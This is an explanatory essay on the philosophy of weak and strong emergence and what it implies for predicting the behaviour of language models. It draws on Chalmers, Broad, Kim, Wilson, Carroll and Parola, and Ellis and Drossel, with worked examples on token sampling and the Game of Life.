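# Strong emergence and whether AI behaviour could be unpredictable in principle

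## What emergence and prediction mean for an AI system

Emergence occurs when a whole has a property or behaviour that none of its parts has alone and that few people would guess from looking at the parts one by one. Ant colonies and market prices are the usual examples. Philosophers have argued about emergence since the nineteenth century, and the hardest question is how much someone could deduce about the whole from complete knowledge of its parts. Often a person with that knowledge could work out the emergent property, given enough time. Philosophers call a property strongly emergent if it arises from the parts but no one could deduce it even from complete knowledge of them.

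The question arises for AI because of how developers make current systems. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that the programmers of a large language model write its training procedure, not its abilities. Training starts from a network of random numbers and adjusts billions of them until the network gets better at predicting text. The developers then test the network to find out what it can do. If some of its behaviour were strongly emergent, nobody could forecast that behaviour even if they knew every number in the network, and this would limit any safety method that relies on such forecasts. Judging whether this is possible requires knowing what the machine does when it runs.

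### A language model as a computation

A language model is a program that continues text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, set out the steps. A tokenizer cuts the input into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The network turns this list into vectors, one row of numbers for each position, by a long series of multiplications and additions with its weights, the numbers that training left behind. An operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, so the vector $h$ at the last position can reflect the whole input. From $h$ the program computes a score for every token $i$ in the vocabulary,

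$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i,$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are again weights. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

The operator chooses the temperature $T$. A high value spreads the probability more evenly, and a low one piles it onto the top-scoring token.

In the tutorial's toy example, the model in a customer-support assistant has four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. At $T=1$, their scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The program divides the range from 0 to 1 into consecutive intervals of these lengths, draws a number between 0 and 1, and picks the token whose interval contains that number. A draw of 0.50 gives "look up the order", and a draw of 0.70 gives "escalate the case". The program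 then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. It starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same series of draws. Hydari and Iqbal use this to show that two copies of a model with the same weights, input and seed must write the same text. At each step, both copies compute the same probabilities from the same input. Because their draws also match, they choose the same token, so their inputs are still the same at the next step. The argument assumes that the arithmetic gives the same results in both copies.

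A language model on a busy server often does not give the same output when it is run again with the same prompt and settings. Computers round their results, so the order of an addition can affect the last digits. In double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. A server groups many users' requests into batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. If the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, this difference is enough to swap them, and all the text that follows may change too. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes such swaps at temperature zero, where the program always takes the top token and draws no random numbers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also traces differences between temperature-zero runs to numerical precision.

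This variation comes from rounding rather than any fundamental indeterminism in the machine, and engineers can remove it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software built on routines whose results do not depend on the batch. Still, the variation shows that "full knowledge" of an AI system has to include the weights, the code, the hardware specification, the random seed and every input the system receives. On a shared server, those inputs include other users' requests.

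### Weak and strong emergence

In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) distinguished two meanings of "emergence" used by scientists and philosophers, a distinction he repeated in *Strong and weak emergence* (2006). A high-level phenomenon is strongly emergent when truths about it are "not deducible even in principle from truths in the low-level domain". It is weakly emergent when truths about it are unexpected, given the principles that govern the low-level domain. Strong emergence thus depends on what can be deduced in principle, while weak emergence depends partly on what the observer finds surprising. Taken literally, the definitions allow a property to be both. It is more convenient to reserve "weak" for properties that are surprising but deducible, which are the cases that matter for the contrast.

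The standard example of weak emergence is the glider, a pattern in the Game of Life. The mathematician John Conway invented the game, and Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, introduced it to the public. It has no players. The board is an endless grid of square cells, each either live or empty, and each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every step all cells change at once, by these rules:

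- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
- A live cell with fewer than two or more than three becomes empty.
- An empty cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.

Here is what the rules do to one arrangement of five live cells:

```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4

.#..      ....      ....      ....      ....
..#.      #.#.      ..#.      .#..      ..#.
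###.      .##.      #.#.      ..##      ...#
....      .#..      .##.      .##.      .###
```

Readers can check the frames by counting live neighbours. At step 0 the top cell has only one, so it becomes empty. The square just below the middle of the bottom row has three, so it becomes live. After two steps the shape is a mirror image of itself, slightly shifted. After four it has its original form again, one cell further down and one to the right.

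The cells are fixed squares that can only switch on and off, so nothing on the board has moved. The rules do not mention movement or gliders, and few people reading them for the first time would expect an object that travels. Yet the glider can be fully deduced from the rules and the starting position, as the four frames show, so Chalmers counts such patterns as only weakly emergent. Because the rules are the same everywhere on the board, the cycle must repeat as long as nothing is in the glider's path, and after a million steps the glider will be 250,000 cells down and 250,000 to the right.

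Some outcomes take more work to deduce. Conway followed another arrangement of five cells, the R pentomino, for 460 steps and could not tell whether it would ever settle down. Gardner later reported that programmers at Case Western Reserve University had run it until it fell into a repeating cycle after 1,103 steps. This too is weak emergence, because the outcome follows from the rules and the starting arrangement, even though the programmers found it by working through the steps.

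Chalmers attached to his paper a 1990 note that lists connectionist networks, the forerunners of today's models, and the Game of Life among its examples. He wrote that the emergent properties in all of these examples are deducible, perhaps with great difficulty. He accepts only one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness, though he sees nothing incoherent in basic laws that would apply only to certain arrangements of parts. CSET states more bluntly, in a footnote, that definitions of strong emergence "certainly do not apply to deep learning", but it doesn't give the argument this claim needs.

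### Four things to predict

The term "deducible" doesn't specify what is to be deduced. For an AI system there are at least four possibilities, and some are far harder to deduce than others.

With full knowledge, predicting a single output for a known input is the easy case, because a second copy of the model run under the same conditions will produce the same text.

A developer who is about to release a model usually wants to know about its behaviour over all possible inputs, such as whether any prompt can get it to write working malware. Running prompts one at a time can't answer this because there are too many of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{20}$ different texts of twenty tokens, or about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ by Hydari and Iqbal's count. They were counting outputs, but the calculation is the same for prompts. A machine that tried a trillion prompts a second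 would need roughly $3 \times 10^{74}$ years, and real prompts run to thousands of tokens. Any firm answer has to come from an argument about the weights that covers great numbers of inputs together, much as four frames of the glider are enough to predict a million steps.

A model that has not yet been trained has no weights to run or analyse. To predict its abilities, a forecaster has at best the training program, the data and the record of smaller models. That record can be misleading, since some abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models. In theory, someone with the exact data, code and seeds could carry out the training and observe the result, but that would be building the model rather than forecasting its abilities.

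The remaining candidate is a system's behaviour in an open setting, where nobody knows the inputs in advance. Many systems now work as agents. A program around the model reads its output as an action, such as a database query, carries it out, feeds the result back to the model and repeats. Hydari and Iqbal observe that a fixed seed cannot keep a web page or a database row from changing. Small differences also grow. In the support example, one draw leads the assistant to check the order records and another leads it to hand the case to a human, and from then on the two runs receive different information. Forecasting the outcome would require forecasting the customer and the database as well as the model. Failure to do this is not evidence of strong emergence, since a calculator is just as unpredictable to someone who does not know which keys other people will press.

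### Three meanings of "in principle"

The phrase "in principle" is ambiguous about who is predicting. Chalmers has in mind a reasoner without limits, including limits on time and memory. He calls it a "Laplacean superbeing", after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect able to calculate the whole future from the present state of every particle. If a property is strongly emergent, even the superbeing cannot deduce it from the parts.

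A more modest reading replaces the superbeing with a person who can run the system, or an exact copy of it, and observe what it does. With a finite number of runs, that person can learn the output for a known input, but very little about the system's behaviour across all possible inputs. The answer may also come too late to be a warning if the copy takes as long to reach the event as the original does.

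Real developers, auditors and regulators are even more limited, because they work to budgets and deadlines, and those outside the company often cannot see the weights. When they call a system unpredictable, they usually mean that they could not have predicted its behaviour in time with the tools they had.

Disputes about whether AI is unpredictable "in principle" often depend on which of these tasks and reasoners a writer has in mind. The same is true of claims about the Game of Life, which is a cellular automaton. For Chalmers, the patterns of cellular automata follow straightforwardly from the rules and the starting state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* holds that knowing in advance what the game can do is impossible "in a mathematically precise sense". Both are right, because Chalmers means one known starting pattern, while the encyclopedia means a single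 procedure that would settle, for every starting pattern, whether it eventually dies out. The encyclopedia also quotes the social scientist Joshua Epstein on "macro-surprises despite complete micro-knowledge". He is describing ordinary researchers who know the rules but have not yet seen the result, so his remark is consistent with both claims. Similarly, a proof that the superbeing could deduce everything a model will do would be of little use to a regulator, and the regulator's surprise would not count against the proof.

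### Interpretability, safety evaluation and oversight

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations. In the toy example, the last vector is (1.0, 0.5) and the weights for "look up the order" are (2.0, 1.0), so the score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5, and four-fifths of it comes from the vector's first component. A researcher would want to know what that component represents, which of the customer's words made it large, and whether it plays the same role in other conversations. Real models have thousands of components at each of many layers, and none is labelled. The work is attractive because an explanation of a mechanism could cover inputs that nobody has tried.

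Safety evaluations test a model for dangerous abilities or tendencies, mostly before release. CSET describes an early experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks. The models of the time did not seem to help. In any such test, the testers see a limited number of outputs, from which they have to infer how the model would behave on all inputs or in an open setting. CSET notes that evaluations can generally show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

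Oversight is the broadest of these terms and covers everything people do to detect, limit and correct what an AI system does, before and after release. Much of it does not require predicting the exact output. For agents, Hydari and Iqbal recommend that operators log the entire run, including each action and each tool's response, and that guardrails check an action before the system executes it. A rule that a person must approve every refund above a set sum applies whichever token the support assistant's generator picks, although someone has to anticipate the need for a rule about refunds.

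## Why strong emergence would defeat prediction, and when it would not

The English philosopher C. D. Broad gave the classic statement of strong emergence in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). He wanted a middle position between two views of living things. Mechanists thought an organism's behaviour followed from the chemistry of its parts, while vitalists such as Hans Driesch thought organisms contained an extra ingredient unknown to chemistry. Broad agreed with the mechanists that there was no extra ingredient, but he thought a chemist who knew everything about the parts might still be unable to predict what the organism would do.

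### Laws that connect levels

Broad called a property of a whole emergent if every whole with the same parts in the same arrangement has it, but nobody could deduce it, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other arrangements. One of his examples was silver chloride. Silver and chlorine combined in the right proportions and structure always form a product with the same properties, so chance plays no part. But "so far as we know", Broad wrote, the law connecting those properties with silver and chlorine is "unique and ultimate", meaning that it does not follow from any more general law. He called such laws "trans-ordinal" because they connect one order or level of nature with another (*Emergent Properties*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

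Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who reasons perfectly and sees the structure of atoms as easily as people see haystacks. If the emergent theory of chemistry is true, he wrote, even the archangel could not predict the properties of silver chloride "without having observed samples of those substances". That condition still allows the archangel to find out what silver chloride is like the way chemists do, by making some.

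Kim (2009), in *Supervenient and Yet Not Deducible*, argues that Broad's position is close to contradicting itself. Broad says that the parts completely determine the emergent property, and also that a perfect reasoner could not deduce it from them. But a perfect reasoner can deduce whatever the premises entail, so if the parts and their own laws settle the property, the reasoner should be able to deduce it.

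The contradiction goes away if the parts and their own laws determine the property only when combined with the trans-ordinal law. Kim doubts that this is what Broad meant by "determined", but he thinks Broad would happily grant that emergent properties follow once trans-ordinal laws are among the premises. On this reading, the archangel lacks a premise that an observation can supply but reasoning cannot.

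### Emergent qualities and emergent behaviour

Chalmers keeps Broad's model and applies it to the one case he considers clear, consciousness. A system is conscious, in his sense, if there is something it is like to be it. He gives two reasons for thinking that physical facts do not determine the facts about experience. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. And the idea of a world physically identical to ours in which nobody has any experiences seems coherent.

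He still expects an exact duplicate of a person's brain to have the same experiences as the original. In philosophical terms, consciousness supervenes on the physical, which means there is no difference in experience without some physical difference. But he thinks this holds only because of further basic laws connecting brain states with experiences.

Other philosophers reject the argument. Wilson (2024) replies in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* that the scientist's physical knowledge was never complete. If experiences are physical states, some physical facts may be learnable only by having the experience.

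A forecaster can leave that dispute open because Chalmers distinguishes emergent qualities from emergent behaviour. An emergent quality is a new basic property, such as experience, while emergent behaviour comes from new basic laws about what the parts do. He calls these configurational laws, a term he takes from the philosopher Brian McLaughlin. A configurational law applies only when parts are arranged in a certain way, and nobody could derive it from the laws that govern the parts elsewhere. It involves downward causation, in which the state of the whole changes what the parts do, beyond anything their own laws would produce. Either kind of emergence could exist without the other, so there are four combinations.

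| | **No configurational laws** | **Configurational laws** |
|---|---|---|
| **No emergent quality** | Everything follows from the parts and their laws. Behaviour is predictable from the parts. | All basic properties are physical, but certain arrangements have laws of their own. Forecasts from the parts go wrong for those arrangements. |
| **Emergent quality** | The quality exists but affects nothing physical. Behaviour is as predictable as if the quality did not exist. | The quality helps to direct the parts. Forecasts from the parts go wrong wherever it does so. |

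The top left is the ordinary physicalist picture, and the glider belongs there. Chalmers describes the other three.

Epiphenomenalism, at the bottom left, is the view that experience is real but has no physical effects. If this view is correct, the archangel can never deduce what coffee tastes like to someone. But speech is a movement of lips and air, so the archangel can predict every word the coffee drinker says about the taste, including any claim that physics leaves the taste out. The archangel could likewise predict the text written by an AI system that was conscious in this way, because the system's feelings would make no difference to what it wrote.

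In the right-hand column, behaviour escapes the laws of the parts. Chalmers thinks quantum mechanics is the most likely place to find a real case. On some interpretations, a quantum system follows one equation most of the time but jumps suddenly when it is measured. Nobody knows exactly what counts as a measurement. If a measurement requires some large-scale arrangement, the rule for the jump is a configurational law. On a further variant, consciousness causes the jump, which puts the case at the bottom right. Chalmers leaves open whether any of this happens, and he knows of no compelling evidence for failures of deduction outside quantum mechanics and consciousness.

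The two cells on the right differ in what exists, but the forecaster's task is the same in both. If experience supervenes on the physical, a given physical arrangement always comes with the same experience, and that experience always has the same effect, or the same probability of producing it. A forecaster can therefore predict the effect from the arrangement without considering the experience.

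Experience, at the bottom left, is thus a case where deduction fails but the prediction of behaviour succeeds. The reverse is also possible, because whether something is deducible depends on which facts the deduction starts from. Chalmers suggests that someone who knew where every atom was throughout space and time could deduce all the facts about molecules, even if the laws of chemistry did not follow from the laws of physics. But such a record includes the future, and forecasters have at best the present state and the laws, so only deduction from those matters for prediction. If there are configurational laws, someone with the full record could deduce what the whole system did, while a forecaster using the present state and the ordinary laws would get it wrong.

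### How long the surprise would last

The Game of Life can show what a configurational law would do to a forecast. Suppose the game kept its three ordinary rules and gained a fourth, under which a solid square of 100 by 100 live cells, with nothing near it, stays exactly as it is. Under the ordinary rules alone, one step would leave only a thin outline of 396 live cells. Each cell inside the square has eight live neighbours, and each cell along a side, other than the corners, has five, so all of these would become empty. The four corners would survive, and 98 new cells would appear outside each side.

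A player who had studied only small patterns would know the ordinary rules perfectly and would forecast the outline, but the board would still show the solid square. The forecast would fail because the fourth rule is about the whole square, not because the player reasoned badly or overlooked anything about single cells. After seeing one such square stand still, the player could write the rule down and forecast the next one correctly.

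Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, write the same idea as a general equation. Let $a_i$ be the state of one part, say an electron, and $a$ the state of the whole system. In slightly simplified notation, the state of the part a moment later is

$$a_i(t+\Delta t) = E_{\text{self}}[a_i] + E_{\text{int}}[a_i, \text{neighbours}] + \sigma_i[a]\,E_{\text{new}}[a_i, \text{other parts}].$$

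The first term is what the part would do by itself, and the second is the influence of the parts it interacts with directly. The third contains a filter, $\sigma_i$, which depends on the whole system. The filter is zero in small experiments and nonzero only in special arrangements, perhaps when atoms form a brain. Physicists who collide a few particles at a time could therefore test the first two terms very accurately and never detect the third.

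Carroll and Parola classify this as a kind of weak emergence, because the future still follows from the states of the parts once the third term is in the equation. Chalmers anticipated that someone could describe a configurational law as a very complicated law about the parts. He says the point would survive in a new form, which is that the simple laws, those without a clause about arrangements, are an incomplete guide. Whichever label we use, a forecaster needs to know whether anyone has found the third term yet.

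So "not deducible from the parts" does not by itself imply "not predictable". If a configurational law holds, people cannot predict the first case, but after that they can use the law like any other. The first case may still be a disaster, and one case may not be enough to learn the law. The player who has seen the 100-by-100 square stand still does not know whether a 101-by-101 square, a rectangle, or a square with one cell missing will do the same. If one rule covers all large shapes, people can find it in a few trials. If every shape has its own rule, as Broad's word "unique" suggests for chemical compounds, then each new shape is another first case. That version would worry AI developers most, because they keep training systems of sizes and designs that nobody has run before.

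For the loss of predictability to be permanent, a further condition must hold, such as the laws never applying twice. If a law depended on the exact position of every atom in a system, its conditions would in practice never recur, and what people learned from one case would be useless for the next. A law that depended on the computation would be easier to discover, because a developer can rerun the model with the same weights and inputs as often as necessary.

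Emergence could also involve chance. Kim points out that if a property appeared at random whenever its supposed conditions held, it would make little sense to say that it emerged from them. He allows that the conditions might instead fix a stable probability, which people could learn and use to forecast how often the property would appear. Similarly, physicists cannot say when a particular nucleus will decay, but they know the half-life. Only individual outcomes would remain permanently unpredictable, as they do in any chance process, emergent or not.

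Carroll and Parola describe a third possibility, which they consider closest to what people usually mean by strong emergence. The whole system might have extra variables that the states of its parts do not fix. Two systems could then be alike in every part and still behave differently. This goes further than Broad or Chalmers, who both hold that the same parts in the same arrangement give the same result. It would defeat prediction only if forecasters had no way to measure the extra variables, because otherwise they could record them along with the states of the parts.

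### The exclusion argument

Kim also has a well-known argument that a higher-level property has nothing left to cause unless it is identical with something physical. Wilson reconstructs it from six premises, using the example of a thirsty person who reaches for a glass of water.

1. **Dependence.** The thirst depends on a state of the brain at the same time.
2. **Reality.** The thirst and the brain state are both real.
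3. **Efficacy.** The thirst has effects. It makes the person reach for the glass.
4. **Distinctness.** The thirst is not the same thing as the brain state.
5. **Physical causal closure.** Every physical effect has a sufficient, purely physical cause.
6. **No overdetermination.** Effects do not have two separate sufficient causes, apart from special cases such as two rocks hitting a window at the same moment.

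The reaching is a physical effect, so by premise 5 it has a sufficient physical cause, presumably the brain state. By premise 3, the thirst also causes it. By premises 2 and 4, these are two real and different causes, so the reaching has one more cause than it needs. Unlike the two rocks, these causes are not independent, because the thirst depends on the brain state. So the six premises cannot all be true.

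The same problem arises even if the thirst causes only another mental state, such as a desire to drink. That desire depends on a brain state of its own. If physics is closed, the earlier brain state is enough to produce the later one, and the desire comes with it.

Each premise is rejected by some theory of the mind. Substance dualists, who think the mind is a separate thing, reject premise 1. Eliminativists, who deny that thirst exists, reject premise 2, and epiphenomenalists reject premise 3. Kim rejects premise 4 and identifies the thirst with the brain state. Strong emergentists reject premise 5, because they hold that the thirst has a power the brain state lacks and that physical causes alone are not enough to move the arm. Many physicalists reject premise 6. As Wilson explains their view, the thirst has only some of the brain state's causal powers and no others, so the two causes share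 a single power and do not compete. Of the theories on which the mind depends on the brain, only strong emergentism implies that the laws of the parts would wrongly predict what the person does.

The emergentist can point out that Kim's argument assumes physics is closed, which is an empirical matter. Wilson adds that a new power would not contradict the general equations of physics. Newton's $F = ma$ gives the acceleration for whatever forces there are, and an emergent force would be one more force to include. As a precedent, she cites the weak nuclear force, a new interaction that physicists posited when the beta decay of atomic nuclei seemed to violate conservation laws. A nucleus is a complex object, so she concludes that physicists have no objection in principle to interactions that appear only in complex arrangements.

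Beta decay is a weaker precedent than it seems, because the muon, a particle with no known parts, also decays through the weak interaction, so the interaction does not need a complex arrangement. But beta decay does show how physicists could discover a configurational law. Careful measurements would disagree with the known laws, and physicists would look for the missing term. So far they have found no such term. Carroll and Parola see no reason in known physics to expect a third term for fundamental particles, and many reasons to doubt it, since it would have to avoid runaway instabilities and respect the conservation laws as closely as experiments require. Wilson herself finds little support at present for strong emergence in complex systems without minds, although she argues that human free will is a case of it.

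### What a failed deduction shows

Carroll and Parola also pose a dilemma for strong emergentists. A theory of the parts that covers every state they can be in also covers the states they are in when they make up a brain. If the theory's predictions for the brain are right, the brain's behaviour is not strongly emergent. If they are wrong, the natural conclusion is that the theory was wrong or incomplete all along, and physicists will try to fix it.

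The history of Broad's own examples favours this reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that emergentism lost its appeal soon after 1925, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry blurred the boundaries between neighbouring levels. Broad had written that, as far as anyone then knew, nobody could deduce the behaviour of common salt from sodium, chlorine and their other compounds. *Collapsing Strong Emergence's Collapse Problem* (Fritzman, 2024) describes how Zhang and colleagues used algorithms for predicting crystal structures and found that sodium and chlorine should form other stable compounds at pressures from 20 to 200 gigapascals, including NaCl₃, NaCl₇ and Na₃Cl. They then made NaCl₃ and Na₃Cl by squeezing salt with extra sodium or chlorine in a heated diamond-anvil cell. Predicting these compounds is very close to what the archangel was supposed to be unable to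 do, though chemists had by then tested their methods on a great many known compounds.

The differences between a language model's runs at temperature zero are a small example of the same thing. An engineer would be missing a lower-level fact, the order of the additions.

Wilson gives two reasons not to define strong emergence by failed deduction. First, she says, people who define it this way are really interested in a difference in the world, such as a new power, and use the failure only as a sign of it. Second, the sign is unreliable, because deduction also fails where nobody suspects a new power, as in artificial complex systems. In a passage from her 2021 book that Fritzman quotes, she gives the butterfly effect as an example. Tiny differences in a system's starting state can put its later behaviour beyond calculation "even given the resources of the entire universe", without any new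 law of nature.

The second reason depends on who makes the deduction. The butterfly effect would not stop Chalmers's superbeing, which knows the starting state exactly. Wilson's objection is therefore a good one against anyone who takes "in principle" to mean what a physically possible computer could do, but not against Chalmers.

The two kinds of failure can look the same to human observers, but checking the individual steps tells them apart. In the butterfly effect, every step obeys the known laws and only the long calculation is infeasible. With a configurational law, at least one step departs from those laws. On the altered Game of Life board, for example, a cell with eight live neighbours stays live when the standard rules would have it die.

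Wilson defines a feature as strongly emergent if it depends on a physical base and has at least one power that the base lacks. Fritzman notices that this allows strong emergence without unpredictability, because a new power could still be deducible from full knowledge of the base. Wilson would count such a case as strong emergence, but Broad would not. Wilson's definition may well be better for deciding what the world contains, but Chalmers's is more useful for deciding what people could forecast, because it is about deduction.

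### The collapse problem

Broad would say that nobody could deduce from sodium and chlorine that salt dissolves in water. The philosopher Elanor Taylor replies that sodium has the property of forming a water-soluble compound when it combines with chlorine, and that chlorine has a matching property. If complete knowledge of the elements includes these two properties, the solubility of salt follows from it. Taylor calls this the collapse problem, because the supposedly emergent property collapses into properties of the parts. The same argument works for any example, because whatever the whole can do, the parts have a hidden disposition to do it when they combine in the right way.

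Fritzman sets out a reply for Broad's defenders. Nobody discovered these dispositions by studying sodium. Chemists made salt, saw it dissolve, and then credited the elements with a tendency to form a soluble compound. This puts the conclusion among the premises, and any conclusion can be derived that way. Taylor's side can respond that the archangel is supposed to know everything about sodium, however people learned it. Fritzman expects a stalemate here, and that is probably right if the dispute is about which properties belong to sodium.

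Wilson tries to draw the line in a more principled way. She says powers rest on fundamental interactions. A magnet attracts a pin because of electromagnetism and falls to the floor because of gravity. A power is new relative to a list of physical interactions if it does not rest on any of them. The parts lack the power relative to the original list, but they have it once the list includes the emergent interaction. Taylor objects that this needs a clear way to count powers. She asks whether the power to fall and the power to dive are two powers or one power under two descriptions.

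Fritzman argues instead that nobody could ever carry out the collapse in full. To know all of sodium's dispositions, the archangel would need to know how sodium reacts with everything else at every possible pressure and in every other condition. Fritzman argues that this is more information than the universe can hold. One estimate he cites puts that capacity at $10^{90}$ bits. He concludes that strong emergence is everywhere.

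But storing every answer at once is a different task from working out any one of them. A table with a single bit for every possible twenty-token prompt would be thousands of times too big for the universe, yet a developer can find a model's output for any one of those prompts by running the model. By Fritzman's standard, much ordinary computation would count as strongly emergent, and the term would no longer identify anything surprising about nature.

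The collapse problem matters less for prediction than for metaphysics. Calling the new power a hidden disposition of the parts does not help anyone predict it. Carruth (2018), in *Emergence, Reduction and the Identity and Individuation of Powers*, explains why such a disposition could stay hidden. Two powers might produce the same results in nearly every situation and differ only in one that observers rarely or never encounter. A component could behave as expected in every bench test and still have a disposition that appears only when billions of others surround it in a particular pattern. If "full knowledge" of the parts includes that disposition, the archangel can predict what the whole will do, but people who have only the test results cannot do so until somebody builds the whole and observes it.

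## The claim that computers are already strongly emergent

Most people who believe in strong emergence look for it in minds or living things. In *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers* (2019), the mathematician George Ellis and the physicist Barbara Drossel argue that it occurs in every digital computer. They chose computers because people design and build them, and so can in principle understand what happens at every level. If they are right, every language model is part of a strongly emergent system because it runs on a computer. That would not settle whether the model's behaviour is unpredictable.

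### How a sorting program moves electrons

Ellis and Drossel describe a computer as two stacks of levels. The software stack runs from the application program at the top down through the programming language, assembly language and the operating system to the binary instructions of machine language. The hardware stack runs from charged particles at the bottom up through crystals, transistors, logic gates and components such as memory to whole computers and networks. Compilers and interpreters translate a program down the software stack until the hardware can execute it.

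Their example is bubble sort, one of the simplest ways to put a list in order. The program goes along the list and swaps two neighbours whenever the left one is larger. Given 5, 2, 4, it swaps the 5 and the 2 to get 2, 5, 4, and then the 5 and the 4 to get 2, 4, 5. On the next pass there is nothing to swap, so it stops. Each comparison is a branch where the program either swaps the pair or moves on.

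The hardware carries out a branch by switching transistors on or off. In a common type of transistor, a strip of silicon connects two contacts, and an insulated electrode called the gate sits above the strip. While the gate voltage $V(t)$ is below a threshold, no current flows. Above the threshold, the gate attracts enough electrons to open a conducting channel.

Physicists work out how electrons move from the Hamiltonian, an expression for a system's total energy. For the ions and electrons in silicon, it contains the kinetic energy of every particle and the electrical attraction or repulsion between every pair. The gate voltage adds a term,

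$$H_V(t) = \sum_i e\,V(\mathbf{r}_i, t),$$

where $e$ is the electron's charge and $V(\mathbf{r}_i,t)$ is the potential at the position of electron $i$. As the machine code raises and lowers the gate voltage, this term changes, and so does the equation that governs the electrons. Ellis and Drossel conclude that the electrons' starting state does not determine what they will do. The voltage does, and it follows the logic of the program.

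They argue that the program is a cause because a different program would have different effects. If someone reverses the comparison in bubble sort, the same hardware sends different currents through its transistors, and the list comes out in descending order. The program is also not the same thing as any one pattern of currents, because people can write it in C++ or Python and run it on many kinds of processor. No law of physics requires electrons to sort numbers, and a physicist could not find the result of a computation by working out which outcome minimises energy or maximises entropy.

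The causes extend beyond the software. A customer's agreement with a bank limits how much a cash machine will pay out, and so controls currents in the bank's computers. Ellis and Drossel conclude that physics is causally complete only together with the logical, social, psychological and engineering context in which people write programs and choose data.

They also deny that physicists have ever derived a transistor from the basic Hamiltonian. Physicists instead treat the ions as localised objects, divide the electrons into bound and free ones, ignore the interaction between electrons to calculate energy bands, and add random collisions to calculate currents. Each step replaces the original model with a different one. The physicist Anthony Leggett, whom they quote, thought it "in principle and forever impossible" to derive the theory of bulk matter from microscopic principles. He wrote that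 even the supposed derivations of Ohm's law need assumptions that hardly anyone would have thought of without knowing the answer.

Ellis (2020) combines these arguments in *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology*. He adopts Chalmers's definitions and calls the computer "a convincing case of strong emergence" because its branching logic cannot be deduced from the basic Hamiltonian alone. He also adds his own test: a phenomenon is strongly emergent if it can be derived only with the help of concepts taken from the higher level.

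### Whether the physics leaves anything out

None of this involves a configurational law. Ellis (2012), in *Recognising Top-Down Causation*, says that higher levels act through the laws of physics by constraining what the parts do, and never violate those laws. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) makes a common objection, that strong emergence in consciousness or social behaviour would need causal principles "not anchored in substrate dynamics", which would put it outside scientific method. Ellis's view escapes this objection because a gate voltage is anchored in the substrate. But this also means that a forecaster who checked the computer step by step would never find a departure from the known laws of the kind the solid square made on the altered Game of Life board.

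The Hamiltonian has an extra term because the physicist has drawn a boundary around one transistor, whose gate voltage comes from charges elsewhere in the machine. A Hamiltonian for the whole machine and its power supply would already include those charges' interactions with the transistor. Similarly, someone who watches only a three-by-three window on the Game of Life board can't predict what will happen in it, because a glider may come in from the side. For any given $V(t)$, the equation with the extra term still ordinarily has one solution for each starting state.

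A referee raised a related objection with Ellis and Drossel. Every abstract input has a physical counterpart, so a description of the physical events seems to be enough. They accept that the counterparts exist but insist that the logical levels drive the physical ones, since changing the program changes the currents. That is a reasonable point about causes, and bubble sort does help explain why the list is in order. The point matters less for prediction, because any change to the program also changes the charges that store it, and a forecaster who tracked the charges would detect that.

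Leggett's point about Ohm's law is harder to assess. It shows that physicists need higher-level concepts, but Chalmers's superbeing would not need approximations, because it could solve the original equation for every particle. Ellis's reply is that the basic laws are the same everywhere in space and a crystal is not, so nobody could derive a crystal just by averaging over the laws. But the rules of the Game of Life are the same in all directions, and the glider still travels down and to the right, because its five starting cells are not arranged symmetrically. Similarly, the basic laws may entail a crystal once the positions of the atoms are added, even if the laws alone do not. This assumes that quantum mechanics can account for atoms having definite positions, which Ellis and Drossel dispute. That dispute is part of the measurement problem, which Chalmers left open.

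They also come close to conceding that the program is deducible. They write that nobody could find bubble sort by averaging over the electrons, but that someone "might possibly be able to logically deduce it" from the physical structure and the currents. If that deduction is possible, the program is not strongly emergent from those facts under Chalmers's definition.

### Where the surprises come from

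Ellis and Drossel say that once a program and its fixed data are in memory, "the outcome is uniquely determined", provided the program halts. They deny that anyone could have predicted the outcome from the machine's state before someone loaded the program. That is true, but the unpredictability comes from the person who loads it.

Most of the other examples involve information that arrives while the program is running. An automatic landing system reads its height, the wind and the positions of other aircraft, and turbulence makes the wind impossible to predict. The computer's earlier state does not contain those readings. But if engineers recorded the readings and fed them to the same program again, it would issue the same commands.

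They also list the training of neural networks, because the final weights depend on the examples and their order, which the computer does not have at the start. For a developer who has the examples and a record of their order, training is another program with fixed data, within the limits set by rounding. Some learning programs take a random seed from the exact time they start. Nobody could guess that time precisely, but once the program has read the clock, the seed is another number in memory.

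Quantum events are a stronger case. Suppose a program branches according to when a detector registers the decay of a radioactive atom. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, even complete knowledge of the atom would not be enough to predict that time. But the decay time is still an input to the program, and the atom would be just as unpredictable if no computer were attached. Cosmic rays, which can corrupt a computer's memory, also come from outside the computer, although they are not an intended input.

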